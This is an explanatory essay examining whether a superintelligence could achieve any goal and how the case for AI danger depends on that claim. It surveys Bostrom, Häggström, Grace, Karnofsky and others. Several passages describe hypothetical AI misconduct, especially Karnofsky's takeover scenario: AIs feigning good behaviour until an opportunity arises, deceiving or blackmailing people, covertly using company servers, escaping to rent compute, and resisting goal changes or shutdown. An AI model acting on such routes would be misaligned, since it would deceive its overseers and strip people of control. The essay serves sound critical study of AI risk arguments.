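# Could a superintelligence achieve any goal it sets, and does the case for AI danger depend on it?

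## What does it mean to say that a superintelligence could achieve any goal?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skill. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word roughly this meaning in his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Many arguments that advanced AI is dangerous also assume that such an intellect could achieve whatever goals it had. People hold this assumption, here called the achievement premise, in very different strengths, from something close to omnipotence to little more than the idea that power is useful, and they don't always notice which version they are defending.

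### Intelligence, goals and capability

Bostrom left open how a superintelligence might be built. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue. He excluded Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it was clever in only one area. He also excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things no single person could, but they are too loosely joined to count as one intellect, and they do many things worse than one human would. For example, nobody can hold a live conversation with the scientific community.

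In this literature, an agent is anything that acts to bring about results. Its final goals are the things it wants for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it wants because they help it reach a final goal. For a couple saving to buy a house, the savings are an instrumental goal. A machine "wants" a result in this sense if it picks actions that tend towards that result, whether or not it has feelings.

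The usual example also comes from Bostrom. He imagined a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which resists any attempt to change that goal. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, though it hates no one.

That story makes two assumptions, and someone can accept the first while doubting the second. The first is that a very intelligent machine could have a pointless goal. This is an instance of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The second is that the machine would achieve its goal.

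The doubt is possible because intelligence differs from capability. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Capability is what an agent can bring about, which depends on its skill, resources, surroundings and opponents. A gifted general without an army is intelligent but, for now, has little capability. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 8*, objects that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* assumes without warrant that a large gain in intelligence must bring "a correspondingly large increase in power".

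Davis is right that the definition of superintelligence doesn't settle the matter. The definition covers how well an intellect performs, but not what it starts with or who opposes it. Still, that performance includes social skill and scientific creativity, which people without resources commonly use to acquire some. The general might persuade people to form an army. So there is a real gap between intelligence and capability, but no definition can determine how large it is.

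### The statement of 2003

Bostrom's best-known version of the premise is in the fourth section of the 2003 paper, where he explains why a superintelligence's initial motives matter. He expects it to have great power because of its superior planning and the technologies it could develop. Earlier in the paper, he lists some of these technologies, including molecular manufacturing (building things by controlling individual molecules), self-reproducing space probes, fine-grained control of human mood and motivation, and weaponry "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power".

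From this he concludes that it is "plausible" that the first superintelligence would be very powerful, and adds that "quite possibly, it would be unrivalled". An unrivalled superintelligence could "bring about almost any possible outcome" and "thwart any attempt to prevent the implementation of its top goal". It could kill all other agents, persuade them to behave differently, or block their interference. Even a superintelligence on an isolated computer, able to communicate only by text, might persuade its keepers to release it.

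Bostrom infers that the choice of a superintelligence's top goal is "of the utmost importance". This inference depends on more than the machine's power. If a superintelligence can thwart every attempt to stop it, nobody can correct a badly chosen goal afterwards, but the machine might still correct itself. Bostrom argues against relying on this. Suppose an agent's top goal is X, and it sees that turning itself into an agent that wants Y would make X less likely. A rational agent won't make the change, because it can judge the change only by X, and by that standard it is a mistake. A superintelligence would therefore keep its top goal, whether that goal was friendly or foolish.

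The achievement premise matters here because it affects whether a bad choice of goal can be corrected. If people or rival machines are strong enough to step in, the choice is still bad, but they may be able to repair it. If no one can step in, the error is permanent. The premise only has to be quite possibly true, because even a fair chance of one irreversible mistake justifies taking great care over the choice.

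In the same paper, Bostrom also uses this premise to argue for hope. He finds it "hard to think of any problem" that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help to solve, including disease, poverty, environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering, and he adds that it could give people indefinite lifespans. He ends by advising that we build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", partly because it could protect humanity from other dangers, such as war fought with advanced nanotechnology. His warning to be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, "because we might get it", fits both the hope and the fear.

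So anyone who plays down the powers of a superintelligence to calm the fear has to give up some of the hope too. But doubts about whether intelligence can beat organised opposition weaken the frightening half of the 2003 paper more than the hopeful half. A machine that works on a cure for Alzheimer's disease has people helping it and nobody opposing it, while the paperclip machine has to defeat everyone. Ending poverty or environmental destruction falls somewhere between, since some people profit from them.

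Stephen Hawking put the premise more bluntly in answers to readers' questions that appeared on Reddit in October 2015, which Max Tegmark (2015) reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," Hawking wrote. A superintelligent AI "will be extremely good at accomplishing its goals", and if those goals differ from ours, we are in trouble. He compared humanity to ants whose anthill is in a valley that somebody with nothing against ants wants to flood for a hydroelectric scheme.

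Hawking's "will" is stronger than Bostrom's "quite possibly", but "extremely good" is vague because it doesn't specify who might be resisting. His comparison with ants, which cannot stop a dam from being built, assumes without argument that humans could not resist either. In another answer, Hawking makes a much weaker claim. Crediting the researcher Steve Omohundro, he expects that an extremely intelligent AI would probably try to survive and gather resources, because these "will increase its chances" of reaching whatever other goal it has. If the AI were already certain to succeed, nothing could increase its chances. Hawking therefore relied on at least two different versions of the premise in the same set of answers.

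### Four readings

It helps to separate four versions. Suppose someone says of a certain lawyer that she "can win anything".

Suppose someone says that a lawyer can get her client anything he wants. Taken literally, this means she could bring back his dead wife, which no court can do. Likewise, the *literal reading* of the achievement premise is that a superintelligence could bring about any outcome at all.

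The *dominance reading* is that a superintelligence could bring about almost any physically possible outcome, even against organised human opposition. It is like saying that a lawyer can get whatever a court has the power to grant, even if the other side hires every other lawyer in the country.

On the *good-odds reading*, a superintelligence has a high enough chance of taking power that trying serves its goals better than its best alternative. A client with a claim worth $100,000 and a 30 per cent chance of winning at trial faces a similar choice. Leaving costs aside, a trial is worth $30,000 to her on average, so she does better to settle if the other side offers $40,000 and to go to court if it offers $10,000, even though she will probably lose. Decision theorists call the quantity she is comparing expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible results, each weighted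 by its probability. Her better option changes with the offer even though her chance of winning stays the same. In the same way, whether the good-odds reading holds for a given AI depends on what it can expect if it doesn't try.

The last reading, the *usefulness reading*, is that more power would raise a superintelligence's chance of reaching its goals, whatever that chance is now. Power means the ability to influence a wide range of outcomes. For example, another month to prepare and the money for an expert witness would help nearly any litigant, whether her case is strong or close to hopeless. This doesn't mean that she should do whatever it takes to get them.

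These readings are worth separating because evidence against one may not refute a weaker one. No machine can send a signal faster than light, which refutes the literal reading but not the dominance reading, because the machine's human opponents can't do so either. Many brilliant people in history lost to less brilliant people with more soldiers, which is evidence against dominance, at least for differences in intelligence of the size found among humans. But these defeats don't show that a superintelligence with a one-in-three chance of winning would be wrong to gamble. And even if its chance were so slim, or its alternative so comfortable, that gambling made no sense, more resources could still be useful to it.

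The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. An author might show that almost any agent would find more computing power helpful, which supports the usefulness reading, and then describe a superintelligence disarming nuclear states without having shown that it could.

The stronger readings also don't always imply the weaker ones. An AI might be able to overpower humanity but have nothing to gain by it, because people already give it what its goal requires. Dominance would then hold, but good odds, as defined here, would not. In 2012 Bostrom allowed for a similar case, in which people might be able to arrange matters so that an AI best serves its final goal by promoting human welfare. He didn't find this reassuring, since the AI would turn on people as soon as it expected to do better without them.

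### Which reading Bostrom's words support

The 2003 sentence supports the dominance reading, as a serious possibility, but not the literal one. Bostrom wrote "almost any possible outcome", which excludes impossible outcomes and some possible ones. He doesn't say there which kind of possibility he means, but his later work suggests the physical kind. In his 2012 account of a superintelligence that spreads through space, the spread ends when the expansion of the universe makes it "physically impossible" to reach more matter. The 2003 sentence also goes beyond the good-odds reading, because "unrivalled" and "thwart any attempt" describe winning against resistance and involve no comparison with a next-best option.

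By 2012 Bostrom had also made dominance an explicit condition. He defines a superintelligent singleton as a superintelligent agent with no significant intelligent rivals or opposition, which can therefore set global policy alone. He says such an agent would have reason to gather resources without limit. By contrast, an agent that has no easy way to acquire resources, or that competes with others of similar power, may not find the effort worthwhile, and he says uncertainty about powerful rivals complicates the picture in ways nobody yet fully understands. He says only that the first superintelligence would "potentially" gain a decisive advantage. This position is more careful than simply asserting that superintelligence wins, but it leaves open how likely a superintelligence is to have no significant rivals.

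In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom still expects a superintelligence to provide cures for all diseases and therapies that restore the old to youthful health, though he calls the risk of launching one substantial. The size of these benefits affects how much risk is acceptable. If people alive today have 40 years left on average, they would have about 1,400 if medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the probability that launching superintelligence at once kills everybody, the launch raises average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. Bostrom also considers a case in which medicine adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing itself resists treatment. Life expectancy after a successful launch is then 60 years instead of 1,400, and the highest acceptable risk drops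 to one third. The argument for accepting the risk therefore depends heavily on how much a superintelligence could achieve.

Bostrom's view of the setting has shifted. In 2003 he thought that going from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, which would give the first superintelligence a long lead. The 2026 paper keeps a single launch as a simplification, but Bostrom grants in a footnote that the actual transition may be a "more continuous and distributed process" of small advances. In *«L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années»*, an undated interview with the Swiss news site Watson, he counts the gradual improvement of AI as good news, because a sudden breakthrough would have left much less time to prepare. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a 2024 draft by Bostrom, raises the possibility of a "cosmic host", powers in the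 wider universe whose preferences or agreements set norms that a superintelligence from Earth would do well to respect. That idea is speculative, and a machine could be subject to such norms and still have no equal on Earth. Gradual arrival bears more directly on the dominance reading, since a superintelligence that appears among near-equals has rivals from the start.

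## How are intelligence, ability and the choice of goals related?

A doctor and a poisoner may have the same knowledge of pharmacology but different goals. Either may fail, because the patient may be too ill to save and the victim may not drink the poisoned tea. A person's goals, her skill at working out how to achieve them, and her success are therefore separate matters. The achievement premise is about success, but people can easily end up defending it with claims about goals or skill.

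### Which goals could an intelligent agent have?

The orthogonality thesis concerns only the choice of goals. Bostrom, who named it, pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point represents an agent that could exist. A very intelligent agent might care only about human welfare, or only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows for some exceptions, since a very unintelligent system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

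Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, defends the orthogonality thesis but thinks it is false if taken literally, because some goals are exceptions. Some refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient. Others are unmanageable, such as a goal that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He sets these aside and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. He argues that anyone who denies this for some goal must hold that no efficient algorithm with that goal could exist in the real world, and therefore that a whole society determined to build one would fail, even with a million years and huge resources. He also points out that human goals already vary widely, as religious saints, serial killers and conceptual artists show, and that a digital copy of any of their minds would presumably want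 what the original wanted.

These arguments are persuasive about what could exist but weaker about what people could build, and Armstrong accepts that he hasn't proved the thesis in the second case. Bostrom likewise notes that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible but not easy to produce. The thesis is compatible with every future superintelligence being kind, since it only means that nobody can infer the kindness from the intelligence.

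The orthogonality thesis also implies nothing about whether an agent will achieve its goals. Suppose an agent's only final goal is to send a message faster than light. It has a place on Bostrom's graph like any other agent. It could be the best physicist who ever lived, but if current physics is right, it will never achieve that goal.

### A measure based on results

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define intelligence in a way that would suit a person, a dog or a machine. They compared definitions by psychologists and boiled them down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Then they turned the sentence into a formula:

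Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

The symbols have the following meanings.

- π is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probabilities of what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will get. The reward takes the place of a goal. If an environment pays for winning at chess, then winning at chess is the goal there.
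- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, averaged over everything that might happen.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is therefore the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
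- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's score.

The measure gives simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that fits the four numbers equally well and continues with 58. They want the measure to reward agents, on average, for preferring the simple answer.

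*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind this weighting. The dispute matters because changing the weights can change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter concede that the ranking can also depend on the kind of computer used to measure program length. No one can calculate the score exactly, because no algorithm computes K. The measure is "only asymptotically computable" (Legg and Veness, 2011, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*), so turning it into a practical test is not straightforward.

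Even an agent with a high score can fail badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks, "Yes or No?" He gives you the note if you say yes and keeps it if you say no. After a few rounds, any intelligent player says yes every time. But the man has decided to shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter still call yes the intelligent answer, because it was the best one given what the player knew.

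A simplified version of their measure, with two buttons and three environments, shows how such a failure affects the score. In the first environment, the left button gives a reward of 0.05 in each of twenty rounds and the right button gives nothing. In the second, the buttons' rewards are swapped. If each of these environments takes two bits to describe, each has a weight of 1/4. The third environment, a trap, takes five bits to describe, so its weight is 1/32. In each of its first twelve rounds, the left button gives 0.01 and the right gives nothing, but in the thirteenth and last round, the left gives nothing and the right gives 0.8.

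One agent learns by trying the wrong button twice and then sticking with whichever button has given a reward. The other always presses right, regardless of reward.

| Environment | Weight | Learner's reward | Stubborn agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left pays | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Right pays | 1/4 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Trap | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Weighted total | | 0.453 | 0.275 |

The learner is clearly more intelligent by this measure, but the stubborn one is the better choice to send into the trap.

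Specialized programs provide a less contrived example. Legg and Hutter describe a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have worked and repeats the best one nine times out of ten. Deep Blue would easily beat this program at chess, but the program gets a higher intelligence score because it can exploit easy patterns almost anywhere, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, has the highest possible score. It considers every environment it might be in, weighted as above, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Hutter proved that it eventually performs optimally in any environment where a general agent can do so. Optimal only means as well as possible, so if an environment gives no reward whatever the agent does, AIXI gets none there.

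### Is the premise true by definition?

Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of abilities such as reasoning and planning, regardless of which abilities produce it. Some critics object that a huge table of ready-made answers might score well without real intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that this is not a problem, because an agent with a high score works well in a wide range of environments "by definition".

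One could object that the achievement premise is a tautology. If a superintelligence is by definition extremely good at reaching goals, it seems to follow trivially that it will reach its own.

If superintelligence is defined by success, a superintelligence succeeds by definition, but whether anyone can build one remains an open question. Suppose a master burglar is defined as a burglar who never gets caught. It follows that there are no master burglars in prison, but a man who is very good with locks still doesn't know whether he is one, and the definition won't help him when he meets an unfamiliar alarm. In the same way, a machine that produces brilliant proofs and plans might not meet the definition of superintelligence. Any reason to doubt that brilliance can overcome organised opposition is also a reason to doubt that the brilliant machine is a superintelligence.

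The alternative is to define intelligence as a cognitive skill. The computer scientist John McCarthy, whom Legg and Hutter quote, called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which implies that the ability has other parts. Bostrom's 2012 definition is also of this type, and he adds that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational about means in every domain. If intelligence is a skill, a superintelligence can fail to achieve its goals, so anyone who expects it to succeed has to explain why.

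The definition of superintelligence refers to performance, but only relative to the best humans. A superintelligence outperforms the best human general if it does better than she would with the same army against the same enemy. If she would have lost badly, the superintelligence might still lose, but less badly.

So the charge is fair against anyone who argues that a machine would have great cognitive skill, calls this superintelligence, and then treats success as part of what the word means. It isn't fair against someone who defines intelligence as skill and gives separate reasons for expecting skill to win. Even the definition by success delivers less than the dominance reading needs. The Legg-Hutter score is a weighted sum, and a very high one implies good results in most simple environments and reasonably good results in many complicated ones. A world full of people trying to stop the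 machine is one particular environment, presumably a very complicated one, and a high scorer could fail there as the learner failed in the trap. (Whether any agent could succeed in every environment is a separate mathematical question.)

Defining intelligence by success makes the achievement premise easier to accept, but it can also make the orthogonality thesis harder to accept, and the case for AI danger usually relies on both. Armstrong uses "intelligent" to mean effective at achieving one's goals in general situations. If that means the agent's own final goals, the physicist who wants to signal faster than light can't be intelligent at all, and the orthogonality thesis is false for every goal that nobody can reach. Armstrong could avoid this by counting how well the agent would do at other goals, as Legg and Hutter in effect do.

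### Does the case for AI danger use two kinds of intelligence?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for AI danger depends on a superintelligence being able to achieve any goal it sets, and that this makes the case invalid. Its first premise, as they reconstruct it, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction.

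They accept both premises, provided that "intelligence" changes its meaning in between. In the premise about control, it means general intelligence, the kind humans have, only more of it. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal without examining the goal itself. But if the meaning changes, the conclusion doesn't follow. (Rivers have banks and banks lend money, but rivers don't lend money.)

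Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using "intelligence" in one sense throughout. They doubt the orthogonality thesis if both premises are about general intelligence. They argue that a person raised to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and drop it, and that an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance should be able to do the same.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the loss of control looks doubtful. The program AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but it threatens nobody because it can't consider anything off the board. Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that realises it would win more games if it had more computing power and nobody could switch it off. Müller and Cannon answer that such a machine is considering more than the game, which is a sign of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who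 looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to work out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

They see no reason why a machine that can think like the general couldn't also think about ethics. They imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo that can grasp that it won't win if someone turns it off, but can't grasp that some things matter more than winning at Go. This limit seems arbitrary to them.

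The mathematician Olle Häggström disagrees. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he points out that being able to think a thought can mean either being able to consider whether a statement is true or being able to come to believe it. A superintelligence could consider any moral claim that a human can. It could also consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would stop it from believing so. Häggström argues that for a machine that cares only about Go, "better" means "leads to more wins at Go". If breaking a promise doesn't reduce its wins, keeping the promise isn't better, and the machine is right not to believe that it is.

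That reply is not enough on its own, since a superintelligence would know that humans mean something else by "better". But Häggström's second answer works even if the machine uses human meanings. Suppose that killing everyone is bad in the sense that it leaves the world with less pleasure and more suffering. The Go machine can agree that this is true and still carry on, because its goal concerns Go.

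Reflection wouldn't usually change what a superintelligence cares about, because it would judge any new goal by its present one, as Bostrom argued in 2003. Häggström finds exceptions. In one, a more powerful AI orders a paperclip maximiser to make preserving ecosystems its new goal. The more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find if the maximiser refuses, and promises to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it obeys. The maximiser obeys for the sake of the paperclips. Häggström concludes that all intelligence is instrumental, since he can't think of any aspect of it that wouldn't serve some goal.

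Häggström admits that this could be wrong, because there might be objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and that would compel any agent who knew them to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and is sceptical of it. He also concedes that his argument is a little circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence could have a stable goal such as making paperclips, which the Tall Order would rule out. He therefore gives the Tall Order some probability, which lowers the risk from AI without removing it. Even if the Tall Order were true, humans might not be safe. If morality demanded as much pleasure as possible, a moral superintelligence might replace humans with some arrangement of matter that feels more of it.

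Bostrom offered a different defence in 2012. He wrote that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent might reason superbly about means but lack the faculty needed to understand those facts. This fits badly with his own definition of superintelligence, because an intellect without that faculty would do worse than humans at ethics, which is surely one of the fields the definition covers. Häggström's defence is better because his machine understands ethics as well as anyone but isn't motivated by it.

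Readers who discussed the paper with Müller and Cannon online made the same distinction between considering a moral claim and acting on it. Some also doubted that people revise their final goals as often as they seem to. Someone who wants chocolate, reads how much fat is in it and no longer wants it may simply have cared more about being thin all along. Others objected that a machine which rethinks its goals is safer only if it arrives at good ones. Müller and Cannon replied that they didn't expect the results of such reflection to be random. But results that aren't random can still be terrible for humans. They also granted that the argument may need only the possibility that superintelligence is out of control, not the certainty. They stressed that they had criticised one argument for existential risk and hadn't claimed that there is no such risk. In the paper, they warn that AI with only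 instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage.

The charge of ambiguity therefore fails, at least in its original form. Someone can mean general intelligence in both premises and hold that a highly intelligent machine could understand ethics without being moved by it. A moral realist may reject that view of motivation, but holding it doesn't require using "intelligence" in two senses.

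The point about AlphaGo still holds. Superhuman skill within a narrow frame doesn't put a machine beyond human control, and someone has to show that a wider kind of skill would. Häggström counts the wider kind as more instrumental intelligence, and he writes that enough of it is what a paperclip maximiser needs, because achieving goals is "exactly what instrumental intelligence is defined to be good at". The master burglar example applies here too. The claim that superintelligence would be out of human control is a version of the achievement premise, and neither side argues for it at any length. Müller and Cannon grant it, remarking that it is hard to control entities more intelligent than oneself. Häggström traces it to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected the machines to take control at some stage because they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", which in context means our powers of thought.

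## Why would a superintelligence be expected to get its way?

Turing expected machines to take control because they would outthink people, but he didn't explain how. Other writers have since described many ways this could happen, though one well-known argument is that the result can be predicted without knowing how it would come about.

### Predicting the win without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence, argues in *Belief in Intelligence* that we can expect a better player to win without being able to predict their moves. He can't predict Garry Kasparov's next chess move. He can only guess the move that looks strongest to him, and he would make the same guess if a lesser grandmaster, Mr G., were in Kasparov's seat. But he still believes Kasparov is the better player, so he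 considers a Kasparov win more likely than a draw or a win for Mr G. If Mr G. wins, that is evidence against the belief.

The same thing happens when a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he confidently predicts that they will reach the airport. To predict this, he only has to believe that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city.

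This is a good reply to someone who won't believe that a superintelligence could win until somebody explains how. A beginner will lose to Kasparov even if he can't see how it will happen. But the reply doesn't show that a superintelligence would be in Kasparov's position. People expect Kasparov to win because he has beaten many grandmasters, and no superintelligence has a record against humanity. Kasparov also starts with as many pieces as his opponent, and he would be a riskier bet without his queen. Skill may also fail because there is no way to reach the goal, as when the friend knows every street to the airport but the only bridge has collapsed.

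The argument also applies to any degree of superiority. If a superintelligence is to humanity as Kasparov is to a beginner, it will win nearly every time, as the dominance reading requires. If its advantage is more like Kasparov's over Mr G., it may fail quite often, and the argument supports at most the good-odds reading. Anyone making the argument therefore still has to say what the advantage would consist of and how large it would be.

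### Technology and the superpowers

Bostrom's answer in 2003 was mostly about technology. He argued that a superintelligence would be better at research than any human, and "possibly better even than all humans taken together". It would therefore quickly develop any technology that people can already foresee, and no doubt others that nobody has imagined. His list includes weapons, space probes, very powerful computers, the revival of people frozen after death, and uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run the same mind on a computer. A superintelligence that had all this when nobody else did would be very hard to stop.

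That would establish the dominance reading, but a lot depends on the word "possibly". To count as a superintelligence, a system has to outperform the best individual in practically every field, but in a race for new weapons it would be competing with all the world's laboratories at once. If it can outdo all of them combined, its lead will keep growing, but they may be able to keep up if it can only outdo individual scientists.

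In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. He also describes six "cognitive superpowers" that could help a machine gain one: intelligence amplification, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity.

A superintelligence might start with no forces to command, but its abilities together would make up for much of that lack. Holden Karnofsky summarises the idea in "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined", a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes. In his scenario, the machine does AI research until it has built a system with far greater abilities. It hacks into software all over the world, manipulates people, and makes a fortune for itself or its human allies. It plans well enough to avoid any takeover attempt that humans might detect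 and stop. It also develops weapons that are quick and cheap to build but can overpower armies.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) questions whether these abilities come as a set. It argues that a machine skilled only at prediction and planning might never become good at science or at manipulating people. A machine with all human cognitive abilities would, but it could also reflect on an absurd goal and give it up. The first point is true of planning skill alone, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence already includes scientific creativity and social skill. The point about giving up goals is close to Müller and Cannon's objection, and Häggström's reply to them applies here too.

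I think the word "superpower" hides a bigger difficulty.

The best human hacker can't get into every system, and a slightly better one couldn't either. For the argument that a superintelligence would get its way to work, the machine's hacking has to succeed against people who are trying to keep it out, and its persuasion has to work on people who have been warned. A machine with all six superpowers at that level could dominate the world, but assuming it has them already assumes most of what the argument is supposed to prove.

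### Humans and other species

The analogy with animals is meant to show that an intelligence advantage can be that large. Humans are weaker than gorillas, but the survival of gorillas depends on what humans do, and the usual explanation is that humans are more intelligent. Something more intelligent than humans should therefore end up with similar power over them. If this is sound, it supports the dominance reading, since gorillas would be no match for humans even if they organised. (Human dominance does have limits. People have fought rats for centuries, and there are still plenty of rats.)

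The researcher Katja Grace argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that this explanation of human success is wrong. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes almost entirely from other people's intelligence. People before him shared and accumulated their discoveries, and people around him coordinate through banks and the internet. Without all this, Grace writes, human-level intelligence achieves "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

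Grace therefore doubts that a machine somewhat cleverer than a person would soon have better technology than a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. She allows an exception for tasks that depend on the best individual. If the best mathematicians can solve only problems up to a certain difficulty, the first AI to solve a harder one has overtaken all of them.

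Grace concedes that her objection may not change the conclusion much. AI systems can read most of what humanity has written down, and she guesses that they will be better than people at absorbing it and at coordinating. They may still lack knowledge that people get by copying one another or by inheriting a working factory. Bob's power also depends on his rights and his job, and people may choose not to give AI systems either. An AI's work would not make it richer if its wages went to its owner.

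Gorillas also can't read human books or buy human tools, so every human discovery widens the gap between them and us. Humans, however, could use much of what AI systems discovered, especially if the systems worked for them. Grace sees no reason why moderately superhuman AIs would build up a separate stock of knowledge instead of selling their labour, as households do today. The analogy would be a reason to expect AIs to dominate people only if AIs came to know and own a great deal that people couldn't share.

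### Many copies of a human-level mind

If societies are powerful and individuals aren't, AIs might become powerful by forming something like a society. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that copying an artificial mind costs almost nothing beyond the hardware to run it. Karnofsky bases his main argument on this ease of copying. He imagines an AI about as capable as a person working remotely from a computer, and he doesn't think the danger depends on superintelligence.

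His estimate starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. Computer scientists measure computing in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step of arithmetic. Adapting figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. The rest is division:

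10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of running time

10^16 seconds ÷ 3.2 × 10^7 seconds in a year ≈ 300 million years

The computing power that trained the system could run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, and about 6 per cent of the world's five billion people of working age. If a person works 2,000 hours a year and a copy, which doesn't sleep, works all 8,760, the copies would work as many hours as 1.3 billion people. Karnofsky expects the number of copies to grow, because the AIs could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same machines.

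Karnofsky's figure of 300 million copies depends on the ratio of the computing used for training to the computing needed to run each copy. If running a copy took ten times as much computing and training stayed the same, there would be 30 million copies. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects fewer but faster copies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes millions of them working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Three million copies at 100 times human speed would do as much thinking in a year as Karnofsky's 300 million, though Amodei notes that they might have to wait for the physical world to respond.

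AIs that run on other people's computers would struggle to take over by force, because the owners can switch them off. Karnofsky argues that the AIs would mostly behave well at first and wait for an opportunity, as people often do before a revolution. Meanwhile, companies and governments would put more of them to work, perhaps operating robots and military drones. The AIs would then need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run servers and factories safely. They might deceive or blackmail people into renting one for them, or honestly promise to treat their helpers well after taking over. They might also use a company's servers for themselves while making it look as if the servers were doing the company's work. They could use such a base to make money, recruit more people and develop weapons.

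Keeping the number of AIs small might not prevent this. As long as large amounts of computing power are for rent, a single escaped AI could make a few copies of itself, find some human allies and rent more computing power.

Karnofsky's case depends heavily on an assumption he makes for the sake of argument, that the AIs work together against humanity. He considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so no one side could defeat the rest. He replies that if the AIs side with each other, the outcome depends on the strength of all AIs compared with all humans. But if the AIs assigned to guard a bank's computers do guard them, humans will also have millions of tireless workers on their side. Copies of one system may well share its goals, which makes an alliance between them more likely. It is harder to see why systems with different goals would ally with each other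 rather than with humans, unless they expected to share the gains.

With that assumption, Karnofsky's argument implies that AIs would have a serious chance of defeating everyone. This would support the good-odds reading if the AIs had no better alternative, and dominance if the AI population grew as he expects. Even if the AIs never became strong enough to win, more servers and allies would improve their chances, which is all the usefulness reading requires. None of this requires a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, since a population of human-level AIs might be as loosely joined as a company or the scientific community, neither of which Bostrom counts as a superintelligence.

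### Machines that improve themselves

A machine could also become more capable by improving its own design. Bostrom expected in 2003 that a superintelligence would build better hardware and rewrite its own source code. In 2014 he described the process with a simple equation, which Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, examines in detail:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence and dI/dt is how fast it grows. O, the optimisation power, is the effort put into improving the system. R, the recalcitrance, is how hard the system is to improve. If the system works on itself, O rises as I rises. Bostrom models this as O = αI + β, where αI is the system's own contribution and β is that of outside researchers. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, which is the "intelligence explosion" of many stories about AI.

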